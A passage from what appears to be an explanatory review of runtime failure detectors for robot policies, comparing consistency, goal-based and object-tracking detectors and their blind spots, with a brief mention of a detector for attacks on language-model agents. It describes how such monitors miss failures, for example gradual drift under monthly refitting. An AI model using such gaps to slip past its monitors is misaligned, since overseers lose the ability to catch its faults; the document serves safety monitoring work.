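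Agia's experiments show a similar gap. When policies failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off course, the consistency detector caught only 44% of failures. Agia therefore added a model that compares video of the robot with a description of its task. Together, the two detectors caught 93%. The added model requires a description of the intended goal, although it does not infer the robot's actual goal.

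Better features can also help. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the objects in a scene as well as the robot's gripper. Its best detector measures how far each object's path is from the nearest demonstrated path for that object, and whether the objects move together in the usual way. It can flag a misplaced cup even when the arm's movement looks normal. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, its alarms scored 0.68 and 0.64 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the strongest existing methods. This works when the demonstrations show where each object belongs. If they included deliveries to both A and B, the detector would also need the day's assignment.

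In Agia's simulated box-closing task, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the observations were flagged all of these successes. The consistency detector flagged only 7% of them, because the policy's plans remained stable. A goal-based detector would not flag a sensible new route to the intended goal, such as that of Dee and Hogg's pedestrian, if the detector's map is correct.

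Behaviour-level detectors detected noise in the lander's sensor readings almost immediately, but were poor at recognising delayed readings. Mittag and colleagues added both faults to the recordings after the flights, so the lander had flown normally and a goal-based detector watching the actual flight would have had nothing to detect. If a faulty sensor did send a robot towards A instead of B, a goal-based detector would raise an alarm, but it might wrongly infer that A was the robot's goal.

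A behaviour-level detector should flag a purposeful policy that suddenly starts to act at random, but it won't flag one that has always acted at random, because that behaviour is normal for the policy. A goal-based detector may assign a goal to an always-random policy with high confidence unless "no goal" is among its possible explanations.

Random behaviour also makes real changes harder to detect. If a robot has always turned right at a junction, one left turn is suspicious. But if it has always chosen left or right with equal probability, it must turn right seven times in a row before the run has less than a 1% chance of occurring under its normal behaviour.

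### One policy's normal behaviour

None of these detectors needs the policy's objective, but they need different kinds of access to the policy. Most of those in the lander test use only recorded states and actions. Agia's consistency detector must sample many plans from the policy in the same situation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, sampling 256 plans per step took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for a detector that used only observations. The method of Römer and colleagues also uses the part of the policy's network that processes observations. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes MindGuard, a detector for language-model agents that needs the model's internal attention weights and so cannot be used with closed models.

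Engineers can fit a behaviour-level detector to any policy, even one that acts at random, but the false-alarm guarantee covers only that policy under conditions like those in the recordings. A replacement policy, even a safer one, may set off constant alarms because it behaves differently, so engineers have to record new runs and refit the detector. Rolland and colleagues' detector is a partial exception because it compares behaviour with expert demonstrations of the task. It can stay in place when the policy changes if the new policy moves the objects in much the same way as the experts did.

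The detector also depends on someone choosing suitable normal runs. If a car followed too closely in all of them, the detector will not flag tailgating and may flag a safe following distance. The robot studies use only successful runs, so the task influences the detector through the choice of data. But a successful run can still be unsafe, as when a robot delivers a parcel after narrowly missing a pedestrian.

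Refitting the detector can make this worse. Suppose operators refit the car's detector every month to its latest runs, and the car's following distance shrinks by 1% a month. No month looks unusual compared with the one before, but after five years the following distance is only 55% of the original.
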